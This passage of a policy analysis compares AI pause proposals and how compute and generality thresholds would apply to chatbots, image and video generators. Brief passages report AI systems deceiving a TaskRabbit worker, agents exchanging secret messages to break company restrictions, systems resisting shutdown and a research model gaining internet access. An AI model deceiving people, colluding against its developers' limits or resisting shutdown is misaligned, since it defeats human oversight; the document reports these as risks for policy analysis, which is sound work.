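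According to Stan, the bill as introduced covers any system that outperforms humans in most domains or tasks, as well as any system able to plan and carry out the destruction or disempowerment of humanity. An image generator clearly does not meet the second criterion, and it should not meet the first either. Even if a court treated portraits, logos and landscapes as separate tasks, they would hardly make up most of the mental tasks people do.

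Another list of abilities is much more likely to cause trouble. Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) reports that Casar highlighted a ban on systems with "superintelligence precursor characteristics", including the ability to help design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, deceive humans, and modify the system's own functions.

The capacity to "deceive humans" can be read narrowly or broadly. Suppose someone uses a video generator to make a realistic clip of a mayor taking a bribe, then posts it as genuine, and viewers believe it. On the narrow reading, the user deceives the viewers. The generator has no information about them and no aim that their mistake would serve, and it would produce the same clip for a satirist who labeled it as a joke. On the broad reading, a system can deceive humans if its output can make them believe something false. Any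 realistic video generator could do this, and so could Generative Fill when a driver uses it to add a dent to a photo of a car.

The narrow reading fits the bill's purpose better. The list describes precursors of superintelligence, and a system that hides its actions from its overseers is a more plausible precursor than one that makes convincing video. Courts also often interpret an ambiguous word by the words around it, and one of those here, "self-modification", concerns what a system does by itself.

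Weapons design fits that pattern less well, because a system that helps a terrorist design a weapon has the listed ability even though the terrorist supplies the intent. A prosecutor could therefore argue that the list covers dangerous tools as well as systems that act on their own. A video company would probably win this argument, but its executives might not want to risk a 20-year sentence to test it. The sponsors could remove most of the doubt by writing "deceive its developers or users about its own actions".

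Chatbots would be harder to exempt than video generators, even under the narrow reading. The Future of Life Institute cites OpenAI's finding that people could prompt GPT-4 to trick a worker on the odd-job site TaskRabbit into solving a Captcha, a test meant to keep out automated programs. A chatbot from 2023 therefore had some capacity to deceive humans.

Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026) objects that, by the sponsors' own account, AI already in use has the traits the bill would ban. *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, from the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders, gives this objection some support by citing OpenAI agents that exchanged tens of thousands of secret messages and worked together to break the company's restrictions. If such behavior shows a banned ability, the ban would apply to existing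 systems.

Casar said that the bill would not pause all AI and that he was excited about medical breakthroughs. The weapons item on the list could hinder those breakthroughs too. In 2022, researchers showed that a model built to generate therapeutic drugs could propose new biochemical weapons instead, another example the Future of Life Institute cites.

The importance of these lists depends on what happens to a system that has one of the listed abilities. Roll Call describes a ban on such systems, while Stan describes self-modification as a warning sign to watch for. The sponsors' materials from early September also differ on systems that can resist shutdown. The press release includes them among the systems the bill would ban, but the accompanying summary describes the new agency supervising the removal of that ability.

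A ban could force companies to withdraw their chatbots, which neither the 2023 letter nor the MIRI treaty would do. A requirement to remove the ability to deceive would be easier for a video company to meet, since a visible label on every clip would arguably take away much of the clip's power to deceive. Nobody knows how to remove that ability from a chatbot as reliably. If the department used the list only to decide what to monitor, all these products could stay on sale.

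### Limiting buildings instead of models

Six months earlier, Sanders had introduced a bill to restrict data centers. Its findings quote the 2023 letter and the later statement against superintelligence. The announcement from Sanders' office, *Sanders, Ocasio-Cortez Announce AI Data Center Moratorium Act*, also cites the heads of Google DeepMind and Anthropic, who said they would support slowing down if others did too. However, the moratorium does not restrict the training or release of any model.

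The bill halts the construction and upgrading of "artificial intelligence data centers". A site qualifies in either of two ways:

- Its operator uses it to develop or run AI models "at scale", a phrase the bill leaves undefined.
- It has a capacity above 20 megawatts and either delivers at least 20 kilowatts to a single rack of servers or uses liquid cooling.

The second route does not mention AI, so a 25-megawatt center for weather forecasting would qualify if it had liquid cooling. The first route has no minimum size, so a small building that ran a popular image generator could qualify too.

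This approach treats a chatbot, a video generator and Generative Fill alike, and it lets companies keep training frontier models in their existing data centers. If half the power in a 20-megawatt center went to H100 chips drawing 700 watts each, it could run about 14,000 of them. At the speed assumed earlier, they would reach 10^25 FLOP in less than three weeks. Under the moratorium, existing data centers could therefore host training runs that PauseAI and the Sanders–Casar bill would stop.

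Over time, the limit would force companies to choose between uses for their chips. The bill counts server racks as part of a data center, so replacing old racks with faster ones might be an illegal upgrade. A company with a fixed supply of chips might give up video generation first, since a five-second clip can occupy a chip for half an hour. Or it might serve fewer free chatbot users and keep training its next model. Because the bill leaves that choice to the company, it is a poor way to stop one particular kind of AI.

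The moratorium would last until Congress expressly ended it and passed one or more laws meeting a long list of conditions, including protections for workers and electricity customers. One condition is that the federal government review and approve "artificial intelligence products" before their release. Because this condition refers to products and has no size limit, it could cover a new version of Photoshop with generative features. Photo-editing software might therefore face stricter rules after the moratorium than during it.

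The U.S. Senate bill also prohibits exporting chips and computers to countries without comparable laws if the buyer would use them in an AI data center or to train or run models at scale. An illustrator in such a country could still buy an American laptop and run a small image model on it, but a local company could not buy American servers to offer the same model to millions of people.

### Pauses that companies chose

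Several AI companies had promised to pause under certain conditions before any of them paused in 2026. According to the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders, Anthropic said in 2023 that it would pause scaling or delay deployment if its models outpaced its safeguards, and Meta and OpenAI made similar statements about stopping development in 2025. These promises depend on each company's judgment of its safeguards, so outsiders could not tell in advance which models the promises covered.

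OpenAI paused some of its work twice in 2026. Axios reported that on August 18 the company announced a two-week halt to some reinforcement learning, a training method that rewards a model for good results. According to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), the company then paused the training and evaluation of its most capable models from September 20 to October 1, after a research model gained limited access to the internet. Both pauses covered internal work and left existing products running, so people could still use ChatGPT to write text or make pictures.

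Dario Amodei announced on November 30 in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that Anthropic would delay pre-training its next model. The delay does not stop the company's smaller research projects. Anthropic has also stopped the general release of new frontier models until its filters against misuse improve, and it will wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for capabilities research. Customers can still use the Claude models already on sale.

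A company that pauses its own work can name the training run it means to stop, so it does not need a general definition of advanced AI. Company pauses are therefore quick to adopt but of little help to someone drafting a law.

### The proposals compared

The table gives the most likely effect of each proposal, with the main uncertainties. "Embedded features" means functions such as Generative Fill.

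| Proposal | Chatbots | Image generators | Video generators | Embedded features |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 open letter | Halts training of models more powerful than GPT-4; existing ones stay | Dedicated models fall outside | Dedicated models fall outside | Keep working; might miss upgrades from large general models |
| PauseAI's main pause | Halts training of most new models better than GPT-4 | Exempt if narrow | Exempt if narrow | Keep working; same possible loss of upgrades |
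| PauseAI's approval rules | New training runs above about a billion parameters need approval, as do deployments | Same rules, read literally | Same rules, read literally | New versions might need approval |
| MIRI draft treaty | Bans training above 10^24 FLOP and post-training above 10^23; existing ones stay | Same limits, unless a carve-out applies | Same limits; the largest models might exceed them | Keep working, with large groups of chips under monitoring |
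| Sanders–Casar pause on advanced AI | Halts development at 10^25 operations or more | Most dedicated models fall outside | Most dedicated models fall outside | Keep working; sellers of advanced models might later need a charter |
| Sanders–Casar precursor list, if it is a ban | Could remove existing chatbots | Covered only on a broad reading of "deceive" | Covered only on a broad reading of "deceive" | Covered only on a broad reading, or if the feature calls a banned model |
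| Data center moratorium | No direct limit; computing capacity stops growing | Same | Same, with more pressure because video needs more computation | Same for features that run on servers; none for those on a user's own computer |
| OpenAI's pauses, August and September 2026 | Halted some work on new models; products stayed | Existing products stayed | Existing products stayed | No direct effect |
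| Anthropic's pause, November 2026 | Delays the next model and general release of new frontier models; existing ones stay | No effect on other companies' models | No effect on other companies' models | Features that call existing Claude models keep working |

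## Setting a size limit across text, image and video models

The compute limits in the pause proposals range from 10^22 FLOP in MIRI's draft treaty to 10^25 in PauseAI's plan and the Sanders–Casar bill. A 2023 US executive order, since rescinded, required developers to report training runs above 10^26. These limits apply to text, image and video models alike, so whether a pause covers a particular generator depends on how much compute was used to train it. Developers often don't disclose that figure, so outsiders have to estimate it.

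### Estimating training compute

Epoch AI's *Estimation*, a guide from a research group that keeps a large database of AI models, describes two main methods. The preferred one is to count operations. For a language model, this is the rule given earlier:

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

The Swiss language model Apertus has 70 billion parameters and was trained on 15 trillion tokens, so the rule predicts that training took 6.3 × 10^24 FLOP. *Apertus* (2025) reports 6.74 × 10^24, about 7 percent more.

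For some models, the parameter count needs adjusting. In a mixture-of-experts model, only some of the parameters process each token, so Epoch AI counts just those. *Hugging Carbon* (Wang, Ming and colleagues, 2026) points out that adapters take more compute to train than their size suggests, because every token still has to pass through the frozen parameters of the main model.

The other method works for any model whose developer has published hardware records:

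training compute ≈ chip-hours × 3,600 × peak speed × utilization

Peak speed is measured in FLOP per second, and utilization is the share of it that the chips achieve. Epoch AI estimates that large training runs reach 30 to 50 percent utilization, partly because chips spend time waiting for data. Training Apertus took around 6 million chip-hours on chips with the same peak speed as the H100. Its reported FLOP come to 32 percent of what those chips could have done at peak speed, which is within Epoch AI's range, so the two methods agree fairly well.

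PPC Land reports that EU guidelines accept either method if the estimate is accurate to within 30 percent. A developer that has measured its own utilization can meet that margin. An outsider who assumes 40 percent utilization will miss it if the true figure is 30 percent.

The compute used to train a diffusion model is easy to overestimate, because the repeated denoising steps that make generating a picture compute-intensive don't happen in training. During training, the network predicts the noise only once each time it processes a picture. Wang and colleagues therefore multiply the number of multiply-adds in one denoising step by the number of pictures processed, and then by six. Also multiplying by 50 steps would overstate the total fiftyfold. Classifier-free guidance adds almost no training compute either. For some versions of Stable Diffusion, the developers prepared for it by leaving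 out the text for 10 percent of the training examples.

Applying the language-model rule to video, with blocks in place of tokens, could give an estimate several times too low. The rule leaves out the computation that relates tokens to one another, which is usually a small part of the total for text. But for the Wan2.1 clip described earlier, Delavande and colleagues' formulas imply that the comparisons between blocks take more computation than the rest of the network.

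### The first Stable Diffusion

The *Stable Diffusion v1-1 Model Card*, published by the model's developer, CompVis, lists 150,000 hours on Nvidia A100 chips. This must mean chip-hours, since 150,000 hours of elapsed time would be 17 years. Divided among the 256 chips listed in the model card, the total is a little over 24 days.

An A100 has a peak speed of 312 trillion FLOP per second with 16-bit numbers. At 30 percent utilization:

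150,000 hours × 3,600 seconds × 3.12 × 10^14 FLOP per second × 0.3 ≈ 5 × 10^22 FLOP

At 50 percent, the result would be about 8 × 10^22.

The card also allows a rough check of the estimate. The developers processed 2,048 pictures at each training step, and version 1.4 took about 1.17 million steps in all, or 2.4 billion pictures counting repeats. If the 150,000 hours cover all those steps, the estimate implies about 21 trillion FLOP per picture, which looks high for a network with under a billion parameters. If the true figure was nearer 3 trillion, the total would be about 7 × 10^21 FLOP, and the chips would have run at less than 5 percent of their peak speed. The training compute for the first Stable Diffusion may therefore have been five times the MIRI treaty's lowest limit or slightly below that limit.

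### Where known models fall

Epoch AI keeps a list of models that probably took at least 10^25 FLOP to train. By mid-2025 it had found 33, and nearly all were language models or multimodal models built around a language model.

For image generators, Epoch AI used Stable Diffusion 3 as its reference point, an openly available model with reported training compute under 10^23 FLOP. It found no dedicated image model above 10^25 FLOP. For video, it used Meta's Movie Gen, which was slightly under 10^25. OpenAI's Sora and Google's Veo 2 made better video than Movie Gen, and both companies had more than enough chips to pass 10^25, so Epoch AI judged that Sora, Veo 2 and Veo 3 were probably above it. It labels those judgments speculative. When it labels a number speculative, the true figure could be about 31 times higher or lower.

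The table combines these figures with those for Apertus, Stable Diffusion and DeepSeek-R1.

| Model | Produces | Training compute (FLOP) | 10^22 | 10^23 | 10^24 | 10^25 | 10^26 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion v1 | Images | About 5 × 10^22, possibly much less | Probably over | Under | Under | Under | Under |
| Stable Diffusion 3 | Images | Under 10^23 | Probably over | Under | Under | Under | Under |
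| Movie Gen | Video | Slightly under 10^25 | Over | Over | Over | Under | Under |
| Sora, Veo 2, Veo 3 | Video | Probably over 10^25 | Over | Over | Probably over | Probably over | Unknown |
| DeepSeek-R1 | Text | About 4 × 10^24 | Over | Over | Over | Under | Under |
| Apertus 70B | Text | 6.7 × 10^24 | Over | Over | Over | Under | Under |
| GPT-4 | Text | About 2 × 10^25 | Over | Over | Over | Over | Under |
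| GPT-4o | Text and images | About 4 × 10^25 | Over | Over | Over | Over | Under |
| Grok-3 | Mainly text | About 5 × 10^26 | Over | Over | Over | Over | Over |

On this evidence, a limit of 10^26 covers only large language models and their multimodal relatives. A limit of 10^25 probably adds a few of the largest video generators, and 10^24 adds Movie Gen. The limit would have to drop to 10^22 to cover most dedicated image generators. Even a limit of 10^23 would not have covered Stable Diffusion 3.

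GPT-4o is a partial exception, because a limit of 10^25 would stop OpenAI from training another model of that size, even if the company expected people to use it mainly for pictures.

Image research is also using more compute. *Panoptic Scene Program Diffusion Transformer* (2026) describes an experimental image model whose development took about 1.1 million hours on Nvidia H200 chips. At 30 percent utilization, that is about 1.2 × 10^24 FLOP, spread over many training runs. The largest language models have grown too. Poleg's *Frontier training compute* charts the record for training compute up to August 2026 and finds that it is still growing exponentially.

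### What 16 chips can do

Scher and colleagues set their limits partly by working out what someone could do with 16 H100 chips, the most that their treaty lets anyone keep outside a monitored facility. They assume 50 percent utilization and 8-bit numbers, which an H100 handles about twice as fast as 16-bit ones:

16 chips × 1.98 × 10^15 FLOP per second × 0.5 ≈ 1.6 × 10^16 FLOP per second

At that speed, the chips need 7.3 days to reach 10^22 FLOP and two years to reach 10^24. The earlier figures of 16 days and more than four years were based on 16-bit numbers and slightly lower utilization. The treaty counts an 8-bit operation as a full FLOP, so a developer who switches to 8-bit numbers finishes sooner but can't do more training in total.

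In about five weeks, the same 16 chips could do as much computation as it took to train the first Stable Diffusion, an estimated 5 × 10^22 FLOP. A small company could train an image model with that much computation on its own premises without permission, and inspectors might never find out.

### Better algorithms, distillation and hidden compute

*How Many Samples Is RL Worth?* (2026) gives an example of better methods weakening a fixed limit on image models. Post-training a model to follow prompts more exactly took about 2,000 chip-hours with one method. A newer method reportedly scored 0.95 out of 1 on the same test after about 90 hours on faster chips. Even allowing for the faster chips, that is about a seventh of the compute.

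Users can get most of the improvement without training the original model further, by having it make 16 pictures for each prompt and keeping the best. Each finished picture then takes about 16 times as much computation, but *Beyond Training* (2026) notes that no existing compute threshold imposes any duty based on this kind of work.

Distillation, which means training a small model on the output of a larger one, makes it unclear which compute should count toward a limit. Suppose a chatbot that uses 100 billion parameters per token generates a trillion tokens of text, and a developer trains the 8-billion-parameter model from the earlier example on them. The training takes about 5 × 10^22 FLOP. Generating the text takes another 2 × 10^23, at 2 FLOP per parameter per token. Under a limit of 10^23, the small model is legal only if the rule excludes the compute used to generate the text.

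This gap is probably tolerable if the pause is meant to stop models more capable than today's, since a distilled model usually falls short of the model it learned from. But the gap is serious if the aim is to keep an existing ability, such as making realistic fakes, out of models that anyone can download.

Regulators also depend on developers to report their compute honestly. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) finds that no existing regime has an independent technical way to check those reports or to confirm that developers have disclosed every run. Public documentation often has too little detail to help. Wang and colleagues found that about 70 percent of the pages for popular language models on Hugging Face, a model-sharing site, gave at most the number of parameters.

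When a language model's developer publishes too little about it, Epoch AI estimates its training compute from its test scores. In trials on models with known compute, these estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average. That is accurate enough to tell a frontier model from a small one, but not to enforce a limit. Qwen-2.5 72B was trained with 7.9 × 10^24 FLOP, but the method estimated 1.5 × 10^25, which would have wrongly put it over a 10^25 limit. Image and video models have no comparable set of standard tests, so Epoch AI relied on evidence such as which clips people preferred.

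### Shared components and discarded runs

An image generator's size depends on whether its borrowed text encoders are counted. The experimental model in *Panoptic Scene Program Diffusion Transformer* has about a billion parameters in the part its developers trained, but 13.4 billion in total, including frozen text encoders. Epoch AI includes the compute used to train such components in a model's total.

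That is reasonable for a database but awkward for a law. Five small companies might download a text encoder that took 10^24 FLOP to train, and each spend 5 × 10^22 FLOP training an image generator around it. If the encoder's training counts each time, all five companies exceed a limit of 10^24 FLOP, though none of them did any large-scale training. If it never counts, a large company could avoid the limit by training a powerful language model, calling it a component, and attaching a small image generator to it.

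A pause can avoid most of this difficulty by counting only training done after it begins, and counting any new component in full the first time someone trains it. The MIRI treaty similarly treats any further training of a model that existed before the agreement as post-training.

Failed experiments raise a similar problem. *A Sovereign, Indic-First, Reasoning Model* (2026) lists the H200 chip-hours used for a new language model, which total about 53,000. At 30 to 50 percent utilization, that is between 6 × 10^22 and 9 × 10^22 FLOP, just under a limit of 10^23. But the list leaves out tests, retries and discarded runs. In the Panoptic project, the work missing from the main paper added about half as much again. If the same were true of the language model, its total might exceed the limit.

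Discarded runs don't make the finished model more capable, which is a good reason to leave them out of the count. But developers learn from them how to train the next model, so a pause that also aims to slow research might count them.

### Equal FLOP, different dangers

The first Stable Diffusion took about the same amount of compute to train as the 8-billion-parameter language model in the earlier example. By 2026 standards, the language model would be a weak chatbot, unlikely to help anyone do much harm, but Stable Diffusion could produce sexual images of real people. CompVis warned at the time that the training data included adult material and that the model was unfit for use in products without extra safety mechanisms.

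Much smaller runs can matter too. *No Safe Dose* (2026), a study of how training data leads image models to produce unsafe pictures, trained 21 models in about 2,600 H100 GPU-hours. At 30 percent utilization, that is about 3 × 10^21 FLOP for all 21 models, less than a third of the lowest limit in the table.

Adapting an existing model takes even less compute. *The Quadratic Geometry of Flow Matching* (2026) adapted the image generator FLUX to a new kind of picture in 14 to 21 hours on one chip. Even if that chip had run at the full speed of an H100 throughout, this would have taken less than 10^20 FLOP, a hundredth of the lowest limit. Someone adapting a model to make fake nudes might need no more. A limit low enough to stop that person would be impossible to enforce and would also stop illustrators and students.

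Size limits are therefore close to useless against deepfakes. They are better suited to preventing loss of control, because developers have so far needed enormous amounts of compute to make the models people fear most.

### The case for a size limit

Defenders of compute thresholds concede many of these faults but argue that the alternatives are worse, at least for now. Scher and colleagues say they would prefer to limit what a model can do, but that nobody can confidently predict this before training it. Developers can predict how many FLOP the training will use quite well, because they have to book the chips.

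*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) says that a threshold can trigger an audit before a training run starts. It says the burden is light because only a few companies can afford frontier runs, and each can afford only one or two a year.

That second advantage is shrinking. The compute used for frontier models has doubled about every six months, according to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) projected about 30 notable models above 10^26 FLOP by the start of 2027 and more than 200 by 2030 (61 to 528, depending on investment). A pause would prevent those models, but the projection still suggests how many developers would want to train one. A limit that affects a handful of companies at first could affect dozens a few years later.

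The limit needs to fall as algorithms improve, but legislatures are slow to lower it. The MIRI treaty lets the head of its technical body change the thresholds immediately in an emergency, for up to 30 days, after which the United States and China must both agree to keep the change. Scher and colleagues also cite arms control as a precedent. In 1974 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to cap underground nuclear tests at 150 kilotons, a limit less open to dispute than a word like "large".

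*Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025) argues that compute and cost thresholds may be the only workable proxy until governments can evaluate AI systems well. In its view, a badly placed threshold does little harm if passing it only means registering a system with the government. But if passing it restricts what a company may do with a model, the government needs to weigh the benefits and drawbacks carefully and be able to adjust the criteria.

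A pause is the more demanding kind of rule. Many experts recommend using compute as a first filter and then examining the models that exceed the threshold, but a pause can't easily do this because a law that forbids the training run leaves no finished model to examine. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (Raman, Madkour and colleagues, 2025) describes compute as the common initial metric for finding models that need further evaluation, and *Beyond Training* calls thresholds a useful pre-screen.

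The MIRI treaty avoids this problem for runs in its monitored range, where inspectors can ask for copies of a model during training and halt the run if the model's abilities look worrying. If other proposals also monitored runs just below the ban, drafters could set the ban's limit somewhat higher, because inspectors might catch a dangerous model that fell below it. This monitoring would require a large staff of competent inspectors, which no government has yet.

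### Limits set in money

The AI Kill Switch Act, introduced in the US House of Representatives in July 2026, measures size in dollars. According to the Office of Rep. Ted Lieu's *House lawmakers introduce bipartisan AI 'kill switch' bill following OpenAI cyber incident* (2026), it would generally cover AI systems developed with more than $100 million worth of computing power, and companies that earn at least $500 million a year from those systems. The bill would let the Department of Homeland Security order a company to restrict or shut down a dangerous system, with penalties of up to $20 million a day for ignoring a shutdown order. A development pause could use the same kind of size limit, though the bill itself is not a pause.

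At $2 per H100-hour and 40 percent utilization, $100 million buys about 7 × 10^25 FLOP. The estimate is crude, but it fits Dario Amodei's statement that Claude 3.5 Sonnet cost a few tens of millions of dollars to train. Epoch AI estimates that model's training compute at 3.6 × 10^25 FLOP, which would cost about $50 million at these prices. Movie Gen would cost about $14 million and the first Stable Diffusion well under $1 million. A $100 million limit would therefore leave out every dedicated image generator in the table and probably most video generators.

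Money has some advantages as a measure. Companies already keep audited accounts, and the phrase "developed with" could cover failed runs and the cost of generating training data, which a FLOP limit might miss. But a company that owns its chips has to set its own price for using them, and it has an incentive to set that price low.

A dollar limit also loosens faster than a FLOP limit. If the price of computing halves, $100 million buys 1.4 × 10^26 FLOP, and better algorithms make each FLOP more useful. A drafter worried about loss of control would have to keep lowering the dollar figure to keep the limit equally strict.

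The revenue test suits a kill switch better than a pause. A system that earns $500 million a year probably has many users, so being able to shut it down matters. But a laboratory with billions of dollars from investors could train the most capable model in the world without any revenue. If a pause covered only companies that met both tests, that laboratory could keep training models.

Revenue is also hard to assign to an embedded feature. Adobe sells Photoshop by subscription, and a regulator would have to decide how much of each customer's fee pays for Generative Fill.

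## Deciding whether an image or video model is narrow or general

Several pause proposals exempt narrow AI or apply only to general systems, so the maker of an image generator has good reason to call it narrow. PauseAI's *Pausing AI development might go wrong. How to mitigate the risks?* explains that the group left "narrow" undefined because developers would have a strong incentive to stretch the word. The group relies instead on its limits on parameters, training compute and expected capabilities.

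The problem remains, because those limits apply to "large, general AI models", and a developer who might have argued that a model is narrow can instead argue that it isn't general. For example, a company could train one network on pictures, text and computer code, sell it as a design assistant, and say that design is a single task.

PauseAI wants to restrict models that can manipulate people, plan strategically and write code, and exempt very narrow models such as the image classifiers that label pictures for self-driving cars. An image generator falls between the two. It does much more than label pictures, but it can't plan or write code, and its pictures manipulate people only if someone uses them for that purpose.

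### Autonomy, generality and intelligence

In *Keep the Future Human* (2025), Anthony Aguirre replaces the single scale from narrow to general with three properties. Autonomy is how independently a system acts, generality is how broad and adaptable it is, and intelligence is how well it performs mental tasks. Aguirre, a physicist who co-founded the Future of Life Institute, wants governments to prevent systems that combine all three at or above the level of the most capable humans. He wants developers to keep building what he calls Tool AI, which can be extremely capable as long as it doesn't combine all three.

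Judging a system by its skill, generality and autonomy works well for image generators. A dedicated generator may draw better than most people and in any style, but even if its pictures were flawless, it would have almost no autonomy, since it makes the picture someone asked for and stops. A chatbot that answers one question at a time is more general but still acts only when prompted. The same language model, working on its own for a day as an agent, could score highly on all three.

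That last case also shows the main weakness of using the test for a pause on training. Autonomy depends partly on the software around a model, and anyone can write that software after training ends. Aguirre's own plan also relies on hard caps on the computation used to train and run AI. It uses the three properties to decide who faces strict liability, meaning that a developer pays for harm even if it wasn't careless. A court can apply the test to a finished system after it has hurt someone, but regulators enforcing a pause would have to apply it before the model exists.

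### The European Union's criterion

The EU has had to draw this line in law, because its AI Act gives duties to companies that provide general-purpose AI models. These include documenting the model and having a policy on copyright. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025) offer a rule of thumb, which the European Commission's *General FAQ* also gives. A model probably qualifies if it meets both of these conditions:

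- Its training compute exceeds 10^23 FLOP.
- It can generate language, as text or audio, or can generate images or video from text.

The compute figure rose during drafting. An earlier working paper proposed 10^22 FLOP combined with the ability to generate text or images, according to a comparison by the law firm Orrick, *Guidelines on the Scope of the Obligation for GPAI Models* (2025). That proposal might have covered the first Stable Diffusion, which the final figure almost certainly leaves out.

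The Commission's experts looked at eight reference models with 600 million to 3.8 billion parameters, according to PPC Land's *EU clarifies AI model thresholds in new regulatory guidelines*. Their training compute ranged from 7.5 × 10^22 to 6.5 × 10^23 FLOP. The Commission describes its threshold as typical for a model with a billion parameters trained on a large amount of data. By the usual rule for language models, that amount of data would be about 17 trillion tokens.

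Neither condition decides whether a model is general-purpose. *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (Technology's Legal Edge, 2025) notes that a model above the threshold can fall outside the category and one below it can fall inside, depending on whether it shows "significant generality". The guidelines don't define that phrase, but they give examples of models that would probably fall outside, including ones built only to model the weather, play chess or transcribe speech. A large transcription model produces text and can pass the compute threshold, so it can meet both conditions and still not be general-purpose.

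Image generators get no such exemption. The Commission acknowledges in its guidelines that image and video models have a narrower range of abilities than language models, but includes them because they can produce many kinds of visual content for many different tasks. In effect, it counts drawing a storyboard and drawing a floor plan as different tasks, while someone worried about loss of control would probably count them as the same one.

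The Commission's choice is reasonable for its purpose, since wrongly including an image model mostly means more paperwork for its developer. A pause that used the same criterion would be much harsher, because it would stop Meta from training another video model like Movie Gen, even though Movie Gen can't hold a conversation. It would also leave odd gaps. A model that only enlarges photographs takes no text prompt, and one that composes instrumental music produces neither language nor pictures, so neither would meet the second condition at any size.

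The EU amended the AI Act in 2026. EUbusiness' *Final green light for simpler, streamlined EU rules on artificial intelligence* (2026) reports that the Council gave final approval in June, and the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing updated since, says the Act will take full effect in 2028. But the 10^23 figure comes from the guidelines, not the Act, so the Commission can change it without new legislation. Classification also matters more than it did in 2025. Stan's *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (2026) reports that on August 2 the Commission gained the power to evaluate models, restrict access to them and fine their providers up to 3 percent of worldwide turnover or €15 million.

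### Three ways to combine a chatbot and an image generator

Applying either the EU's list of outputs or a pause on "language models" requires knowing what kind of model a product contains. This was easier to determine when chatbots produced only text and image generators produced only images. Companies now combine the two in at least three ways, and a pause on training new language models would affect each differently.

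In the simplest design, a chatbot responds to a request for a picture by writing a prompt for a separate image model, which draws the picture. ChatGPT worked this way in 2023 with OpenAI's image generator DALL-E 3, as did the French company Mistral's chatbot Le Chat in 2024 with a FLUX model. A pause on new language models would freeze the chatbot, but the company could keep replacing the image model behind it, so the pictures might keep improving while the chatbot stayed the same.

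The second design puts a language model inside the image generator to process prompts. Alibaba's Qwen-Image uses Qwen2.5-VL, which can also answer questions about pictures. FLUX.2, from Black Forest Labs, uses a Mistral model with 24 billion parameters. In normal use, these language models only encode the prompt for the generator and don't write text.

If the rule covered only new training of language models, a developer could train new denoising networks throughout the pause as long as it reused an old prompt reader. Pictures would probably keep improving, though the generator might not get better at following long or complicated instructions. If the rule instead covered any new model that contains a language model, it would also stop Qwen-Image's successor, because Sun and colleagues would count the prompt reader and the denoising network as parts of a single model.

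In the third design, one network produces both text and pictures. OpenAI described GPT-4o's image generation as built into the model, and Google presents Nano Banana as a Gemini model that makes and edits images. Neither company has published enough for outsiders to know exactly how its model works, but researchers at Meta have described a similar design in detail.

*OneFlow* (Nguyen, Havasi and colleagues, 2025) describes a model that writes by repeatedly inserting missing words into a text. The model can also insert a special token that stands for a picture. The picture begins as noise, which the model removes while it keeps inserting words, so the text and the picture can influence each other. For a comparison at different amounts of training, Nguyen and colleagues started with Llama 3.2, an existing language model with a billion parameters. A lawyer could reasonably describe that work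 as training an image generator or as post-training a language model.

Training the model on text and pictures together, instead of one after the other, made it 4 percent better at answering questions about pictures and 1.5 percent better at making them. These modest relative gains give developers some reason to prefer a single network, but they don't suggest that making good pictures requires one.

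A pause on language models would stop the next version of a language model that also generates images, even if its developer wanted only better pictures. The developer could instead train a separate image model and attach it to an existing language model. That outcome should satisfy someone worried about loss of control, because the pictures would improve without the language model becoming more capable.

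The reverse maneuver is more worrying. A company could train a network that writes and draws, hide the writing function, and release the result as an image generator. If the scope clause covered only what the product shows its users, the model would be exempt. An inspector would need access to the weights to find out whether the network can still produce useful text, perhaps after a little fine-tuning. A carve-out for image generators should therefore depend on what the trained network can do, not just on the features the app offers.

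### Video models that solve puzzles

A model that produces only video might still become general if making convincing video required it to understand the world. The best-known evidence for this comes from Google DeepMind. *Video models are zero-shot learners and reasoners* (Wiedemer, Li and colleagues, 2025) tested whether Google's video generator Veo 3 could perform tasks it had not been specifically trained to do. "Zero-shot" means the model gets an instruction but no worked examples.

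Researchers gave Veo 3 a picture as the first frame of a video, along with a written instruction. They generated 18,384 videos across 69 tasks, judging the results by eye for 62 tasks and scoring them for the other seven. Veo 3 could often outline the objects in a scene, edit a picture or show how a tool would be used. In one of the scored tasks, it had to move a marker through a maze without crossing the walls. With ten attempts at each five-by-five maze, it solved 78 percent, while its predecessor, Veo 2, solved 14 percent.

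The improvement over Veo 2 is impressive, but the 78 percent includes every maze solved in at least one of the ten attempts. Someone who didn't already know the answer would have to work out which video was right. Specialized programs were also still better at some of the visual tasks, including finding the edges of objects.

The version of Veo 3 that Wiedemer and colleagues tested used a language model to rewrite prompts before they reached the video model. They concede that the language model probably solved some puzzles, such as Sudoku, by itself. But they found that Google's chatbot model Gemini 2.5 Pro could not reliably solve the mazes from the picture alone, which suggests that the video model helped solve them.

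In *Scaling Video Generation for Reasoning*, Guo, Wu and colleagues (2026) asked how much computation reliable reasoning would take. They trained video models from scratch on a single puzzle, a 2×2×2 Rubik's Cube. Each video began with a solved cube and showed nine turns specified in the prompt. Only three faces were visible, or 12 of the 24 stickers, so the model had to keep track of stickers that moved out of sight and later came back. A simulator supplied the correct answer for every frame.

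The models learned to draw a plausible cube long before they learned to put the colors in the right places. One model needed about 17 times as much training to get every visible sticker right in an example as to draw the cube's shape. The largest model, with a billion parameters, got all the visible stickers right in 83.7 percent of the frames checked. This took 3.14 petaFLOP-days, or about 2.7 × 10^20 FLOP, which is well under a tenth of the lowest limit in any of the pause proposals.

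Guo and colleagues then gave much smaller networks the same kind of puzzle as a list of colors instead of pictures. The better of two networks with 2.8 million parameters got the final state right 99.86 percent of the time after 20 turns, using about 0.0004 petaFLOP-days. The big video model used almost 8,000 times as much computation and was less accurate over fewer than half as many turns. Reasoning through video seems to take far more computation than necessary when a short list of symbols can describe the problem.

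The best results came from models that generate video one part at a time, each following from the last. Models that produce all the frames together, as Wan2.1 does, never got an entire nine-turn sequence right at any point in training. A regulator may therefore learn more about a video model's reasoning from how it generates frames than from its picture quality.

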